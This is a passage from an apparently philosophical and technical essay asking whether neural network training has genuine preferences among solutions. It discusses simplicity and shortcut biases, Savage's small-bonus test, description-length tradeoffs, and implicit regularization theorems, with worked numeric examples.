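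Many design choices are based on beliefs about the problem. Sterkenburg argues that engineers can choose a set of possible functions because they believe it fits the subject matter. Other choices are more practical. One of his examples is a network that Yann LeCun and colleagues built in 1989 to read handwritten digits. The most natural loss would count mistakes, but gradient descent needs a loss that changes smoothly with the weights, so they used squared error. Any bias from squared error may therefore be due more to convenience than to a belief about digits.

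Designers can also introduce biases they don't know about. Yu, Maddix and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models*, compare two models for forecasting quantities that change over time. The older model, Chronos, sorts each measurement into one of a fixed set of categories and handles the categories like words. Its successor, Chronos-Bolt, treats the measurements as continuous numbers and groups them into patches of up to 16. The developers expected continuous numbers to better preserve the distances between measurements, and they checked the changes on standard benchmarks.

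Other researchers then found, surprisingly, that the older model was better at forecasting chaotic systems. Yu and colleagues showed that larger patches make a model favor slow patterns over rapid ones, and that the newer model's loss pulls its forecasts toward an average. These tendencies work well on many ordinary data sets, but chaotic systems often depend on rapid changes.

The developers wanted accurate forecasts and got a bias toward slow patterns as a side effect. Even if they had known about the bias and kept the design, they might have switched to an equally accurate design without the bias if one had been available.

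Engineers sometimes prefer that a model use certain features. For example, an engineer might smooth an activation function to make a model less sensitive to fine detail, even if that lowers its accuracy. But the engineer's preference doesn't give the training process one, just as a sorting toy doesn't gain a preference because its maker wants the small balls at the bottom.

### Human preferences also depend on bodies

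Someone who thinks that training has real preferences could object that this search for a source sets too high a standard. Human preferences also depend on our bodies, our genes and our early experiences. Langosco and colleagues point out that evolution favored people who left many descendants, yet people tend to care more about things like food and love. We still count a liking for rich food as a real preference, even though it has an evolutionary explanation. Ramanauskas and Şimşek compare the initial weights and training mazes, both determined by their random seed, with genes and environment.

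The objection is correct that a preference can depend on design, so we can't dismiss a bias just because another architecture, image format or seed would have produced a different one. But evolution helped to produce our liking for rich food, and that liking still belongs to us. By the same reasoning, a preference that results from training would belong to the trained network rather than to the training process.

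A defender could instead count the architecture as part of the training process, along with the optimizer and the method of setting the initial weights. The preference would belong to this combination, and the data would be the circumstances in which it chooses. This proposal is reasonable because the combination stays the same while the data change, so we could test it on many different data sets.

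Even then, the two-weight model's bias would be a strange preference, because recording x1 in smaller units reverses it even though the features themselves haven't changed. A shopper who chose apples over pears when the label gave their weight in kilograms, but pears over apples when it gave grams, wouldn't seem to have a settled preference for either fruit. We usually take such reversals as evidence against a stable preference, though not proof, since people do sometimes change their minds because of how someone describes the options.

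A body can also affect choices without creating a preference. Someone who can't tell red apples from green ones may bring home mostly green apples because the shop puts them in front. Similarly, the maze agent that relies on the green grid goes to the yellow gem without ever detecting the red line. The Transformer that failed to learn 18-bit parities in 10,000 steps couldn't have favored parity over another feature either, because it couldn't use parity yet.

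## Whether training gives up accuracy for the favored feature

We can test whether training gives up accuracy for the favored feature by making the neglected feature slightly more reliable than the favored one, then checking which one the network relies on after training.

### The small-bonus test

Inferring people's preferences from their choices can go wrong when they like two options equally. *Revealed preference and indifferent selection* (Danan, 2006) gives the example of a planner choosing for two people. One strictly prefers plan A to plan B, and the other is indifferent but happens to pick B. Adopting A would please the first person and leave the second no worse off, but a planner who treats every choice as a preference will think the two disagree.

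Danan develops a remedy that the statistician L. J. Savage suggested in 1954, which is to add a small sum of money to the option the person passed over. If the person was indifferent, any bonus will switch the choice, but if they strictly preferred the option they chose, a small enough bonus won't.

In Danan's example, someone chooses between bundles of two goods and always takes the larger bundle. If the bundles are equally large, she takes the one with more of good 1, so she picks three units of good 1 and two of good 2 over two of good 1 and three of good 2. Adding a hundredth of a unit to the second bundle makes her take that one instead, although her first choice might look like a taste for good 1. Danan proves that, under certain assumptions, such sudden reversals distinguish indifference from strict preference.

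One of the assumptions is that people never pass over an option they strictly prefer. Danan mentions addiction as a possible exception. Training can be another exception, because it may stop before it reaches the solution with the lowest loss. In that case, the solution it stops at doesn't show how it ranks the solutions.

For a network, the bonus is an advantage in predictivity, and the choice is the feature the network follows when the two conflict. If the bias only breaks ties, the network should switch as soon as the neglected feature predicts the label better. If the bias is a preference, the network should keep following the favored feature even when that feature is somewhat less predictive, and we can measure the preference by the largest disadvantage in predictivity at which the network still does so.

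### The two-weight model when x2 is sometimes wrong

Suppose that x2 in the two-weight model equals 3y in only 90 percent of the training cases and −3y in the other 10 percent, while x1 still always equals y. The average loss is

0.9 × (w1 + 3·w2 − 1)² + 0.1 × (w1 − 3·w2 − 1)²

This is zero only for the weights (1, 0), so there is no longer a tie to break.

Gradient descent still begins by favoring x2. At (0, 0) the slope for w1 is −2, as before. The slope for w2 is 0.9 × (−6) + 0.1 × 6 = −4.8, because the cases where x2 is wrong partly offset those where it is right. With a step size of 0.01, the first step takes the weights to (0.02, 0.048). When x2 is right, x1 then contributes 0.02 to the output and x2 contributes 0.144, which is 7.2 times as much.

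| Steps | Contribution of x1 | Contribution of x2 when it is right | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.76 | 90% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 90% |
| 50 | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.16 | 90% |
| 100 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 100% |
| 300 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.005 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.001 | below 0.000001 | 100% |

For the first 78 steps, the model follows x2 whenever the inputs conflict, so it gets a tenth of the cases wrong. From step 79 it follows x1 and gets every case right. Eventually all the weight is on x1.

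By Savage's test, the fully trained model was only breaking ties. Training ends at (0.1, 0.3) if x2 is never wrong, but if x2 is wrong even once in a million cases, training that runs long enough ends at (1, 0). Danan describes this kind of sudden reversal.

But smaller accuracy advantages take longer to have an effect. If x2 is wrong 1 percent of the time, x1 overtakes it only at step 815, and at 0.1 percent it takes about 8,160 steps. A researcher who always stopped after 100 steps would see the model follow x2 whenever x2 was wrong less than about 8 percent of the time. The model would appear to prefer x2 enough to give up eight percentage points of accuracy for it. Stopping after 815 steps would reduce that apparent sacrifice to one point. If the sacrifice keeps shrinking as training continues, the model hasn't finished learning, so we have no reason to call its reliance on x2 a preference.

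Training can permanently give up accuracy for the favored feature if an engineer adds the penalty w1² + w2² to the loss. The model then follows x2 however long it trains, unless x2 is wrong more than one time in six. If x2 is wrong 10 percent of the time, the weights settle at about (0.30, 0.17) and the model loses a tenth of its accuracy. This model passes Savage's test for a preference, but again only because of the engineer's penalty.

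### An easy feature against a more reliable one

In 2020, Hermann and Lampinen ran an experiment on small networks that closely resembled the small-bonus test. Each input was a list of 32 ones and zeros. The first 16 carried an easy feature, which a single layer could extract. The other 16 carried a hard feature, which required more than one layer because it depended on an exclusive-or (whether exactly one of two things is true). The hard feature matched the label 90 percent of the time, and the researchers varied how often the easy feature did, from 50 to 100 percent.

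They trained networks on 256 examples and measured their reliance on each feature with test cases in which the other feature was uninformative. When the easy feature was barely predictive, the networks relied on the hard one, which shows they could learn it. But when the easy feature was right 80 percent of the time, ten percentage points less often than the hard one, the networks already relied on the easy feature more.

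It is less clear that training gave anything up. These networks had more than 50,000 weights, so they could probably have fitted 256 examples almost perfectly whichever feature they relied on. If so, relying on the easy feature reduced accuracy on new cases but hardly affected the training loss, which is all that gradient descent minimizes.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, controlled predictivity and availability separately. They gave each example two hidden numbers, each of which tended to be positive for one label and negative for the other. They multiplied each number by a chosen factor, which plays the same role as the 3 in the two-weight model, and mixed the results into 100 input values. One number, the core feature, predicted the label correctly 90 percent of the time. The other, the shortcut, was usually less predictive but had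 a larger factor.

Some reliance on the shortcut can be reasonable, since two imperfect clues may be better than one. The researchers therefore compared each network with the statistically best classifier and counted as bias only the reliance beyond that classifier's. When the shortcut was right 85 percent of the time and its factor was 64 times as large, the networks relied on it more than the best classifier did, and the excess was greater in deeper networks.

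We calculate from their formulas that the best classifier for these two features is right about 90.7 percent of the time. A network that used only the core feature would be right 90 percent of the time, losing less than one percentage point, while one that used only the shortcut would be right 85 percent of the time, losing almost six.

Networks with only linear layers showed little bias, whereas those with ReLU or another nonlinear activation function showed much more. The original two-weight model is strongly biased even though it is linear, because its features always agree and so the data don't determine the weights. In the 2023 experiments, the features had independent errors as well as shared ones, so one particular weighting was best even when both features were right 90 percent of the time. A linear model that trains for long enough will find that weighting whatever the factors are,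 just as the two-weight model ends at (1, 0) when x2 is sometimes wrong.

Hermann and colleagues also proved, for very wide two-layer networks and with some simplifying assumptions, that availability causes bias in ReLU networks but not in linear ones. So the two-weight model is a poor guide to how much accuracy nonlinear networks will give up for the favored feature.

ResNet-18, a widely used image classifier, showed a similar bias when trained on pictures of a circle and a square whose colors gave information about the label. When the circle was larger, the network relied too much on its color, even if the square's color predicted the label better. This may help explain why image classifiers often rely on backgrounds, which usually fill more of a picture than the object does.

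### Digits above, vehicles below

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) gives the best-known demonstration of a network ignoring a useful feature. Its training set had 50,000 pictures, each with a handwritten digit from MNIST above a small photograph from CIFAR-10. One class always paired a zero with a car, and the other always paired a one with a truck.

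The researchers trained four well-known image classifiers, all of which labeled the pictures perfectly. When they replaced the digits at random, the classifiers' accuracy fell to chance. Replacing the photographs at random had no effect. But the photographs did contain useful information, because one of the classifiers could tell cars from trucks with 95.4 percent accuracy when given only that half of the picture.

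*Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) replicated the experiment and found almost the same result. Accuracy fell to 48 percent when the digits were random and stayed at 99.85 percent when the photographs were random. A regularization method that the paper tested made almost no difference.

This striking bias doesn't show that training gave up any accuracy, because the digits were easier to use than the photographs and, for these networks, more reliable on new pictures. Savage's test requires a bonus for the neglected feature, the photographs, but here any bonus went to the digits.

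Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, found a way to make a network use the photographs. He trained a small fully connected network on the same kind of pictures and found the three strongest directions in each weight matrix, which are the input patterns each layer responded to most. He then retrained the network from new weights with those directions blocked. Each round of training added three more to the blocked set.

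In the early rounds, swapping the zeros and ones made the network wrong nearly every time, while swapping the cars and trucks had no effect. Ordinary training therefore still produced a network that did not use the vehicles. In later rounds, swapping the cars and trucks caused errors on more than 60 percent of the pictures, and sometimes more than 70 percent. The network began to depend on the vehicles only after Yunis had blocked many of the ways to use the digits.

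Even the early networks contained some information about the vehicles. A simple classifier reading their middle layers told cars from trucks about 65 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for the later networks. Yunis warns that both figures are probably too high, because the classifier was large enough to learn a good deal by itself. In any case, the early networks' answers didn't depend on this information.

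The experiment resembles the stricter return test, which blocks the usual route to a bias. Training still produced the bias by other routes, with the network relying on finer and finer details of the digits before it turned to the vehicles. But the digits were presumably still easier to learn than the vehicles in those rounds, so availability can explain the result even if training has no goal.

The training error was also close to zero in every round, while the error on new pictures rose. The digits and the vehicles therefore fit the training data almost equally well throughout.

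### A feature that costs five percentage points

Shah and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the neglected features allowed higher accuracy. Each example was a list of numbers. The sign of one number gave the label in 90 percent of examples. In the rest, that number fell in a narrow range around zero and was no help, so a classifier that used only this number could be right 95 percent of the time. Each of the other numbers determined the label perfectly, but the two classes alternated across seven bands of values. To use one of these numbers, a network had to learn six boundaries instead of one.

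The researchers trained fully connected networks of six sizes, after searching for the best step size, batch size, momentum and weight decay. All the networks relied on the simple number and got about 95 percent of new examples right. When the researchers removed the simple number and trained again on the same number of examples, the networks used the complicated features and got every new example right, so relying on the simple number had lowered their accuracy by about five percentage points.

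Although this looks like the loss of accuracy that Savage's test was meant to find, the networks classified between 98.4 and 99.9 percent of their *training* examples correctly, so they gave up only 0.1 to 1.6 percentage points there. Using the simple number alone, they would have classified only about 95 percent correctly, so they had presumably memorized most of the exceptions.

We can reproduce this pattern by giving the two-weight model a way to memorize. For each training example, we add an input that equals 3 for that example and 0 for all others. Each of these inputs has its own weight, which starts at zero. As before, x1 is always right, and x2 is right in nine of every ten examples. Gradient descent with small steps then ends as follows.

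| Training examples | Contribution of x1 | Contribution of x2 when it is right | Training accuracy | Accuracy on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 100% | 90% |
| 20 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 100% | 100% |
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 100% | 100% |

The training loss is zero in every row because the serial-number weights fit whatever x1 and x2 don't. A new case has no serial number, so the model must rely on x1 and x2. With ten training examples, it follows x2 when the two conflict and loses a tenth of its accuracy on new cases. Further training won't change this, because the slopes are already zero.

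The model could also have fitted the same ten examples with w1 = 1 and every other weight at zero, which would have made it right about every new case. Both solutions have the same training loss. Gradient descent starting with all weights at zero reaches the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. This is an example of implicit regularization, the tendency of an optimizer to reach solutions of a certain kind even though the loss does not favor them.

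The better feature's advantage never affected the final training loss. Suppose a shopper is choosing between two cans, and the right-hand one is a cent cheaper, but an employer refunds everything the shopper spends. If the shopper takes the left-hand can, this doesn't show a preference for it, because the discount made no difference to the shopper. Similarly, a bias can reduce accuracy on new data even if it only decides between solutions with the same training loss.

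The large networks may not have been in exactly this position, because their training accuracy wasn't quite perfect and two networks with the same accuracy can have different losses. But a drop of five percentage points in accuracy on new data doesn't by itself show that training kept the simple feature despite a higher loss.

### Model cost and data cost

In the last table, the model switched from x2 to x1 as the number of examples increased. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) proposes a formula for when such switches happen. The formula comes from the minimum description length principle, that the best explanation of some data is the one that lets us describe them most briefly.

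Imagine that two people have the same photographs, but only one of them has the labels. She can send the labels by first describing a rule for predicting them and then sending whatever information the rule leaves out. A crude rule is short but requires many corrections, while an elaborate rule is long but requires few. The total length, apart from a part that is the same for every rule, is

model cost + N × excess data cost

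N is the number of examples, the model cost is the length of the rule in bits, and the excess data cost is the average number of extra bits per label that the rule needs compared with the best possible predictions. Marty and colleagues propose that a network relies on the feature whose rule gives the smallest total.

Suppose that a rule based on color takes 100 bits to describe and a rule based on shape takes 1,000. Shape is always right, so its rule needs no extra bits to encode the labels. If color is right 75 percent of the time, its rule needs about 0.81 extra bits per label. For N examples, the two totals are equal when 100 + 0.81 × N = 1,000, which gives N ≈ 1,110. The color rule has the smaller total when there are fewer examples than that, and the shape rule does when there are more.

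| How often color is right | Excess data cost of color, in bits per example | Examples at which shape becomes cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.81 | 1,110 |
| 95% | 0.29 | 3,143 |
| 99% | 0.08 | 11,140 |
| 100% | 0 | never |

Under the formula, color wins as long as it fits the data worse by less than 900/N bits per example. The loss of fit that the bias can outweigh therefore halves whenever the amount of data, N, doubles. In the two-weight model without serial numbers, this limit fell in a similar way as the number of training steps increased.

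The researchers tested the formula by training networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was below five. In one version of the task, the digit's shape always determined the answer, and its color agreed with the answer 75 percent of the time. The networks relied on color when trained on few examples but relied on shape when trained on many.

In another version, shape gave the right answer only 85 percent of the time, and color alone was useless because its meaning depended on which of two groups a picture belonged to. A pattern in the last column of pixels identified the group. A network that memorized all 100 patterns could interpret the color and get every answer right. The networks relied on shape when they had a moderate amount of data and switched to the patterns when they had more.

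More data doesn't always make a network use the feature people want. A network that relied on memorized patterns would fail on pictures from a new group, where shape would still be useful. The researchers point out that limited data can protect against this reliance.

To avoid circularity, the researchers measured each feature's model cost in separate training runs, in which they shuffled the other features so that only that feature was informative. They trained networks on increasing amounts of data and added up the extra loss on new examples until learning was complete. A feature that took many examples to learn therefore had a high model cost.

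They used these costs to predict where the switch would happen as they varied the reliability of the features and the number of patterns. The predicted and observed switch points had a correlation of 0.976, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. This is a strong correlation, but the experiments used only small fully connected networks and simple pictures. The networks also switched features gradually, whereas the theory predicts a sudden change because each of its rules uses only one kind of feature.

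### Preference, sound inference or slow learning

The formula appears to describe a preference in the strict sense. It ranks solutions, and a network that follows it trades better predictions for a simpler rule. One bit used to describe the model always counts as much as one bit used to describe the data.

But this wouldn't be a preference for color. Suppose one shop charges a membership fee and has low prices, while another has no fee and higher prices. Someone who wants to spend as little as possible will use the second shop for a few purchases and the first for many. Her choice depends on how much she buys, not on a preference for either shop. Similarly, if training has a preference here, it is for a small total, and using color gives the smaller total when there are few examples.

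The network's solution may be sensible given limited evidence. A rule that guesses at random has a one in 1,024 chance of matching ten yes-or-no labels. If training could select from a thousand such rules, about one would match all ten by accident. So it can be wise to trust a simple rule that is right nine times out of ten over a complicated one that fits perfectly. Marty and colleagues even call memorization the rational solution when there are too few examples to justify anything more structured.

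This explains some of the bias, but not all of it. In the experiment with seven bands, the networks had enough examples to learn the complicated features perfectly, and did so when the simple one was absent. In the version of the two-weight model with serial numbers, x1 is as simple as x2 and is right in all ten examples, yet the model relies on x2 because x2's values are larger. Changing the units would again reverse the choice, and a sound inference shouldn't depend on the units.

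We can justify almost any bias by finding an assumption that it follows from. If we therefore treated gradient descent's bias toward larger inputs as correct reasoning from a prior assumption that they matter more, we would have to call every learner's inferences sound.

The bias could also result from slow learning. Slow learning fully explains the bias in the two-weight model without serial numbers, because the loss of accuracy disappears if training continues. It may also be part of what Marty and colleagues measured, since their model cost measures how slowly a network learns a feature, though in examples instead of training steps.

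The stopping rule makes it hard to separate the effect of more examples from the effect of more training steps. Training stopped after three passes through the data without enough improvement. With 64 examples in each step, a pass through 640 examples takes ten steps, while a pass through 64,000 takes a thousand. Networks with more data therefore had more steps to show progress on a feature they learned slowly. To separate the effects, a researcher could keep the examples fixed and train for longer, then keep the steps fixed and add examples. Paren found that adding examples can also slow a Transformer's learning of a complex feature.

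The most likely explanation for why the networks that ignored the seven-band features stayed that way is a combination of slow learning and memorization. Slow learning alone doesn't explain it. The networks learned the simple feature first, then memorized the exceptions before they had learned a complicated feature. By then the loss was so low that further training barely changed them.

Shah and colleagues studied a network with one hidden layer and two perfectly predictive features, one linear and the other with three bands. They proved that after a number of steps that doesn't grow with the size of the input, the network relies almost entirely on the linear feature, and its weights for the other have hardly changed. The proof covers only this early stage of training, so it leaves open what would happen if many exceptions kept the loss high.

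An experiment could test whether training gives up accuracy for the favored feature by giving the network new examples at every step, so that it cannot lower its loss by memorizing. If the network still relied on the simpler, less reliable feature after very long training, even though it could represent the more reliable one, its loss would stay higher than necessary. We would then have to rule out that it was stuck, for example by starting it from weights that already used the more reliable feature. If training moved it to the simpler feature and the loss rose as a result, that would be much stronger evidence of a preference than any experiment so far.

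## Whether the bias can be written as an objective

When a network can fit its training data perfectly in many ways, we can treat the fit that training reaches as a choice among them, without implying that anything compared the options. Each data set gives a different set of perfect fits. If training has a stable preference among solutions, one fixed ranking should explain its choice for every data set.

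Researchers usually try to express such a ranking as a function, R, that assigns a number to every setting of the weights. They succeed if training always ends at a perfect fit with the lowest R of any perfect fit. Training would then behave as if R were a second objective, with lower priority than the loss.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, defines implicit regularization as a "preference over solutions" that comes from the algorithm, the initial weights, the way the weights determine the function, and the path of training. Including the path makes the definition very broad, because the path can affect which solution training reaches in ways that no fixed ranking of solutions would explain.

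### Removing options that nobody chose

Someone who chooses by a fixed ranking with a single best option will keep choosing that option when a lower-ranked one is removed. Suppose a diner orders fish when the menu offers fish, steak and chicken. If the kitchen runs out of chicken, she should still order fish. If she orders steak instead, no ranking with a single best dish can explain both orders.

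A ranking with ties could explain her orders, since she might like fish and steak equally. But a ranking on which all dishes tie is compatible with any series of orders, so a ranking has to put some dishes above others to explain what she orders.

Adding a training example can rule out some of the solutions that fit the earlier examples. If the solution that training reached before also fits the new example, a training process with a fixed ranking of solutions and no ties should reach it again.

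### Small weights

Linear models with squared loss pass this test, because gradient descent from zero converges to the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. In the two-weight model, that sum is 0.1 at (0.1, 0.3), compared with about 0.111 at (0, 1/3) and 1 at (1, 0). Every step is a multiple of the inputs, (1, 3), and so is perpendicular to the line of perfect fits. The weights therefore reach that line at the point nearest to zero.

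A model with three weights shows the consistency. If we train it from zero on one example with inputs (1, 1, 1) and right answer 3, its weights end at (1, 1, 1). We then add an example with inputs (1, 0, 0) and right answer 1, and train again from zero. The new example rules out many perfect fits, such as (3, 0, 0), but not (1, 1, 1). The first weight now grows a third faster than the others at the start, but the weights still end at (1, 1, 1).

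A linear model trained from nonzero initial weights ends at the perfect fit nearest to those weights. The ranking therefore depends on both the optimizer and the initial weights.

The objective also ranks weights, not features. When x1 was recorded in smaller units, the two-weight model switched to x1, but training picked the smallest weights both times, so one ranking explains both results. A defender of preference can therefore still say that training has a stable preference, but it is a preference for small weights, and which feature it favors depends on the units.

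### Wide margins

Classifiers usually train with a different loss, the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−u)), where u is the output multiplied by the correct label, +1 or −1. This loss approaches zero as u grows but never reaches it. Once a linear model classifies every example correctly, training can keep lowering the loss by scaling up the weights, so they grow without limit. Only the direction of the weights affects which class the model predicts.

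Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved where that direction ends up for linear models trained on separable data, meaning data that some linear model classifies perfectly. If the steps are small enough, the direction tends toward the one that gives the boundary with the widest margin, meaning the boundary farthest from its closest examples, whatever the starting weights.

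The examples closest to the boundary determine the result because the loss falls exponentially as u grows. If u is 5 for one example and 10 for another, the first pulls on the weights about 150 times as hard. Doubling the weights raises that ratio to about 22,000. Adding an example far from the boundary therefore doesn't change the direction the weights eventually approach.

This result also fits a fixed ranking. If the menu contains all the weights for which u is at least 1 on every example, the option with the smallest sum of squares has the widest margin.

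The two-weight model stays at (1, 0) if it starts there and is trained with squared loss, but with logistic loss it moves away, and the second feature's share of the output approaches 90 percent. We calculate that with a step size of 0.01, the share takes about 81,000 steps to reach 80 percent and more than 650 million to reach 85 percent. Soudry and colleagues proved that the distance from the final direction generally shrinks this slowly, roughly as one over the logarithm of the number of steps.

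With logistic loss, the model returns to its usual division between the features even after a push that leaves the loss unchanged. Training never corrects the push. The first weight keeps its head start of 1, but both weights eventually grow so large that this no longer matters.

The ranking also depends on the optimizer. Soudry and colleagues stress that the bias toward wide margins is specific to gradient descent and that Adam, for example, has a different one.

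### What the size of the steps adds

Many theorems about training assume gradient flow, an idealized version of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Real steps are finite, so they leave the smooth path that gradient flow would follow. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, showed that gradient descent more closely follows the smooth path for a modified loss:

modified loss = E + (h/4) × ‖∇E‖²

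E is the original loss, h is the step size, and ‖∇E‖² is the sum of all the squared slopes. The added term penalizes steep places. After one step, the distance from the original smooth path is of order h², and the distance from the modified path is of order h³. Halving the step size therefore cuts the first distance to about a quarter and the second to about an eighth.

We can check this in the two-weight model. With h = 0.01, the first step reduces the gap between the output and its target from 1 to 0.8. Over the same training time, gradient flow on the original loss would reduce it to 0.819, and gradient flow on the modified loss would reduce it to 0.803. In this model the penalty is proportional to the loss, so it only changes the speed of training.

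In other models, the step size can change which solution training reaches. Barrett and Dherin studied a model with weights a and b whose output is a × b × x. If x and the right answer are both 1, every pair with a × b = 1 fits perfectly. Suppose training starts at (2, 0) and the loss is half the squared error. Very small steps lead to about (2.06, 0.49), while a step size of 0.4 leads to about (1.83, 0.55), where the weights are smaller and the surrounding slopes gentler. In their experiments with image classifiers, larger steps also led to flatter solutions, which did better on new images.

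The penalty can't rank the solutions that fit the training data perfectly, even though it looks like a preference for gentle slopes. The slopes are all zero at every such solution, so the penalty is zero there too. Barrett and Dherin point out that the modified loss has the same global minima as the original. The penalty affects where training ends only by changing the path it takes.

Other optimizers follow different modified losses. *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) derives a similar term for Adam that uses the absolute values of the slopes instead of their squares. Depending on the settings and the stage of training, this term can penalize steep places or, more typically, make the slopes harder to reduce.

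### The third weight of a ReLU unit

The ranking by small weights fails for one of the simplest nonlinear models. In *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss*, Vardi and Shamir (2020) studied a single ReLU unit trained with squared loss by gradient flow from zero. ReLU's slope is undefined at zero, so they set the slope there to a positive number to let training begin.

In Vardi and Shamir's example, the unit has three inputs. The first two training examples have inputs (3, −1, 0) with right answer 16, and (4, 2, 0) with right answer 18. These examples fix the first two weights at 5 and −1 but leave the third free. Vardi and Shamir varied the inputs of the third training example and kept its right answer at 0.

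| Inputs of the third example | Third weights that fit all the data | Third weight that training picks |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | Any | 0 |
| (0, 1, 1) | 1 or less | about −0.04 |
| (0, 2, 2) | 1 or less | about −0.11 |
| (0, 5, 5) | 1 or less | about −0.21 |

In the first row, the third example has no effect, and training sets the third weight to 0. In the second row, the example rules out third weights above 1, and training sets the weight to −0.04. A fixed preference would still lead to 0, since 0 is still available and training hadn't chosen any of the values that were ruled out. The last three rows allow exactly the same weights, but training produces a different result in each.

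The third weight gets its final value early in training, from an error that the model later corrects. The first two examples initially push the second weight up, although it must end at −1. While the second weight is above zero, the unit's output for the third example is positive when it should be 0, and this error pushes the second and third weights down. Once their sum is no longer positive, ReLU makes the output zero, the error disappears, and the third weight stops changing. With larger inputs, it ends up further from where it started.

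Vardi and Shamir then proved that no useful ranking R exists for this unit. If R explains every choice training makes, it must give the same value to all weights chosen from the same set of options. Rotating all the inputs rotates the trained weights in the same way, and multiplying the target outputs by a positive number multiplies the weights by that number. Together, these facts link enough ties that R must have the same value for all weights except possibly zero.

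The failure depends on the flat part of ReLU. If the activation function always rises, even slightly, and a single unit trained from zero weights reaches a perfect fit, its final weights are the smallest that fit the data perfectly.

The failure can also be very small. Vardi and Shamir proved that the trained weights are never more than twice as long as the shortest weights that fit the data, where length is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. In the last row of the table, they are less than 0.1% longer. So "training picks small weights" is a good approximation for this unit, though not an exact rule.

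### The same reversal without a network

*Can Implicit Bias Explain Generalization?* (Dauber, Feder and colleagues, 2020) reports similar reversals in stochastic convex optimization. In this setting, each random example gives the learner a convex loss, for which any local minimum is also a global minimum, and the learner tries to make the average loss low. The paper studies SGD with a fixed step size, starting from zero.

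One of their losses has two weights and is zero at every point (a, 1). Gradient descent from (0, 0) goes straight to (0, 1), the nearest solution. Another loss is zero at (a, 1) only when a is zero or more, and its slopes near the start are tilted to one side. The point (0, 1) still has zero loss, but we calculate that gradient descent with very small steps now leads to about (0.19, 1). Both points have zero loss under both functions, so a ranking that explains both results has to count them as equally good.

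Dauber and colleagues varied this construction to show that no fixed ranking works for SGD in general, setting aside constant rankings and some pathological ones. For any other ranking, there is a problem on which SGD ends at one solution even though another ranks better and has equal or lower loss.

They also let the ranking depend on the source of the data, but not on the particular examples drawn from it. When there are about as many weights as examples, or more, they still rule out rankings that rise steeply enough away from a single best point. Looser rankings remain possible, but on some problems they leave too many candidates to explain why SGD does well on new data.

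These results cover a wide range of rankings, but they depend on losses that Dauber and colleagues built for the purpose. The results show that gradient descent doesn't follow a single ranking on every problem. It might still follow one when training a particular architecture on ordinary data.

### A missing entry that grows without limit

A ranking can also fail because researchers looked for the wrong kind. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms* (Razin and Cohen, 2020) studies matrix completion, in which a learner sees some entries of a table of numbers and fills in the rest. The learner is a network with two or more layers and no activation function, so its output is a product of matrices. The paper analyzes gradient flow from small random weights balanced across the layers.

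The paper's main example is a matrix with two rows and two columns. The top right and bottom left entries are 1, the bottom right is 0, and the top left is missing, so any number there fits the data. A norm measures a matrix's overall size, and the common norms are smallest when the missing entry is 0. Other researchers had conjectured that training minimizes one of these norms.

Razin and Cohen proved that, with probability at least one half, the missing entry instead grows without limit as the loss approaches zero. Every norm then grows too, so training cannot be minimizing a norm.

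They suggest that training minimizes rank instead. A table of this size that isn't all zeros has rank 1 if one row is a multiple of the other, and rank 2 otherwise. Every way of filling in this table gives it rank 2, but the larger the missing entry, the closer the table is to rank 1. If the missing entry is 2, changing the bottom right entry from 0 to 0.5 would reduce the rank to 1. If the missing entry is 1,000, a change of 0.001 is enough.

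A ranking by closeness to rank 1 could therefore explain why the entry keeps growing. But no value of the entry is best under this ranking, since a larger one would always rank higher. Razin and Cohen also support the idea with experiments on a nonlinear network, and present it as a hypothesis about deep learning in general. Their theorem counts against one family of rankings, while Vardi and Shamir's rules out all rankings for a single ReLU unit.

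### Results from 2025 and 2026

One reply to Vardi and Shamir is that three carefully chosen examples are weak evidence about ordinary data. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) calls their case a stylized counterexample. The paper studies networks with one hidden layer and very many inputs, and measures how close gradient descent comes to the smallest weights that fit the data. It cites a 2022 result that gradient flow does reach the smallest weights when the examples' input vectors are exactly orthogonal (at right angles to one another).

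*Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (2026) shows that that result depends on a strong assumption about the initial weights. From the start, at least one unit must respond to all the examples with positive labels, and another to all the examples with negative labels. The paper describes a 2025 proof that gradient flow probably does not reach the solution with the smallest weights when the number of units is no more than roughly 2ⁿ, where n is the number of examples. For 20 examples, that is about a million units. The solution's weights get smaller overall as the network gets wider, so the ranking by small weights may become a better approximation in very wide networks.

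Training history can also change how solutions are ranked. *Mirror, Mirror of the Flow* (2025) studies models that express each weight in terms of other weights, such as the product of two. Weight decay gradually changes the function that training effectively minimizes, and the change lasts after weight decay is turned off. Two runs with the same current loss and optimizer can therefore rank solutions differently if their earlier weight decay differed.

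Another approach is to describe the result without a ranking. *Support Vectors and Gradient Dynamics of Single-Neuron ReLU Networks* (Lee, Sim and Ye, 2022) explains the solution a single ReLU unit reaches by identifying particular training examples that determine it.

### How much a failed ranking counts against preference

If no fixed ranking explains which solution training reaches, training has no stable preference among finished solutions. This is good evidence against a preference in the models that these theorems cover. It also counts against one version of the tie-breaking view. A shopper who always takes the left-hand can follows a fixed rule that ranks cans by position, even if the shopper doesn't care about position. Training a ReLU unit doesn't rank finished solutions even in this sense, because the solution it reaches depends on the path training takes.

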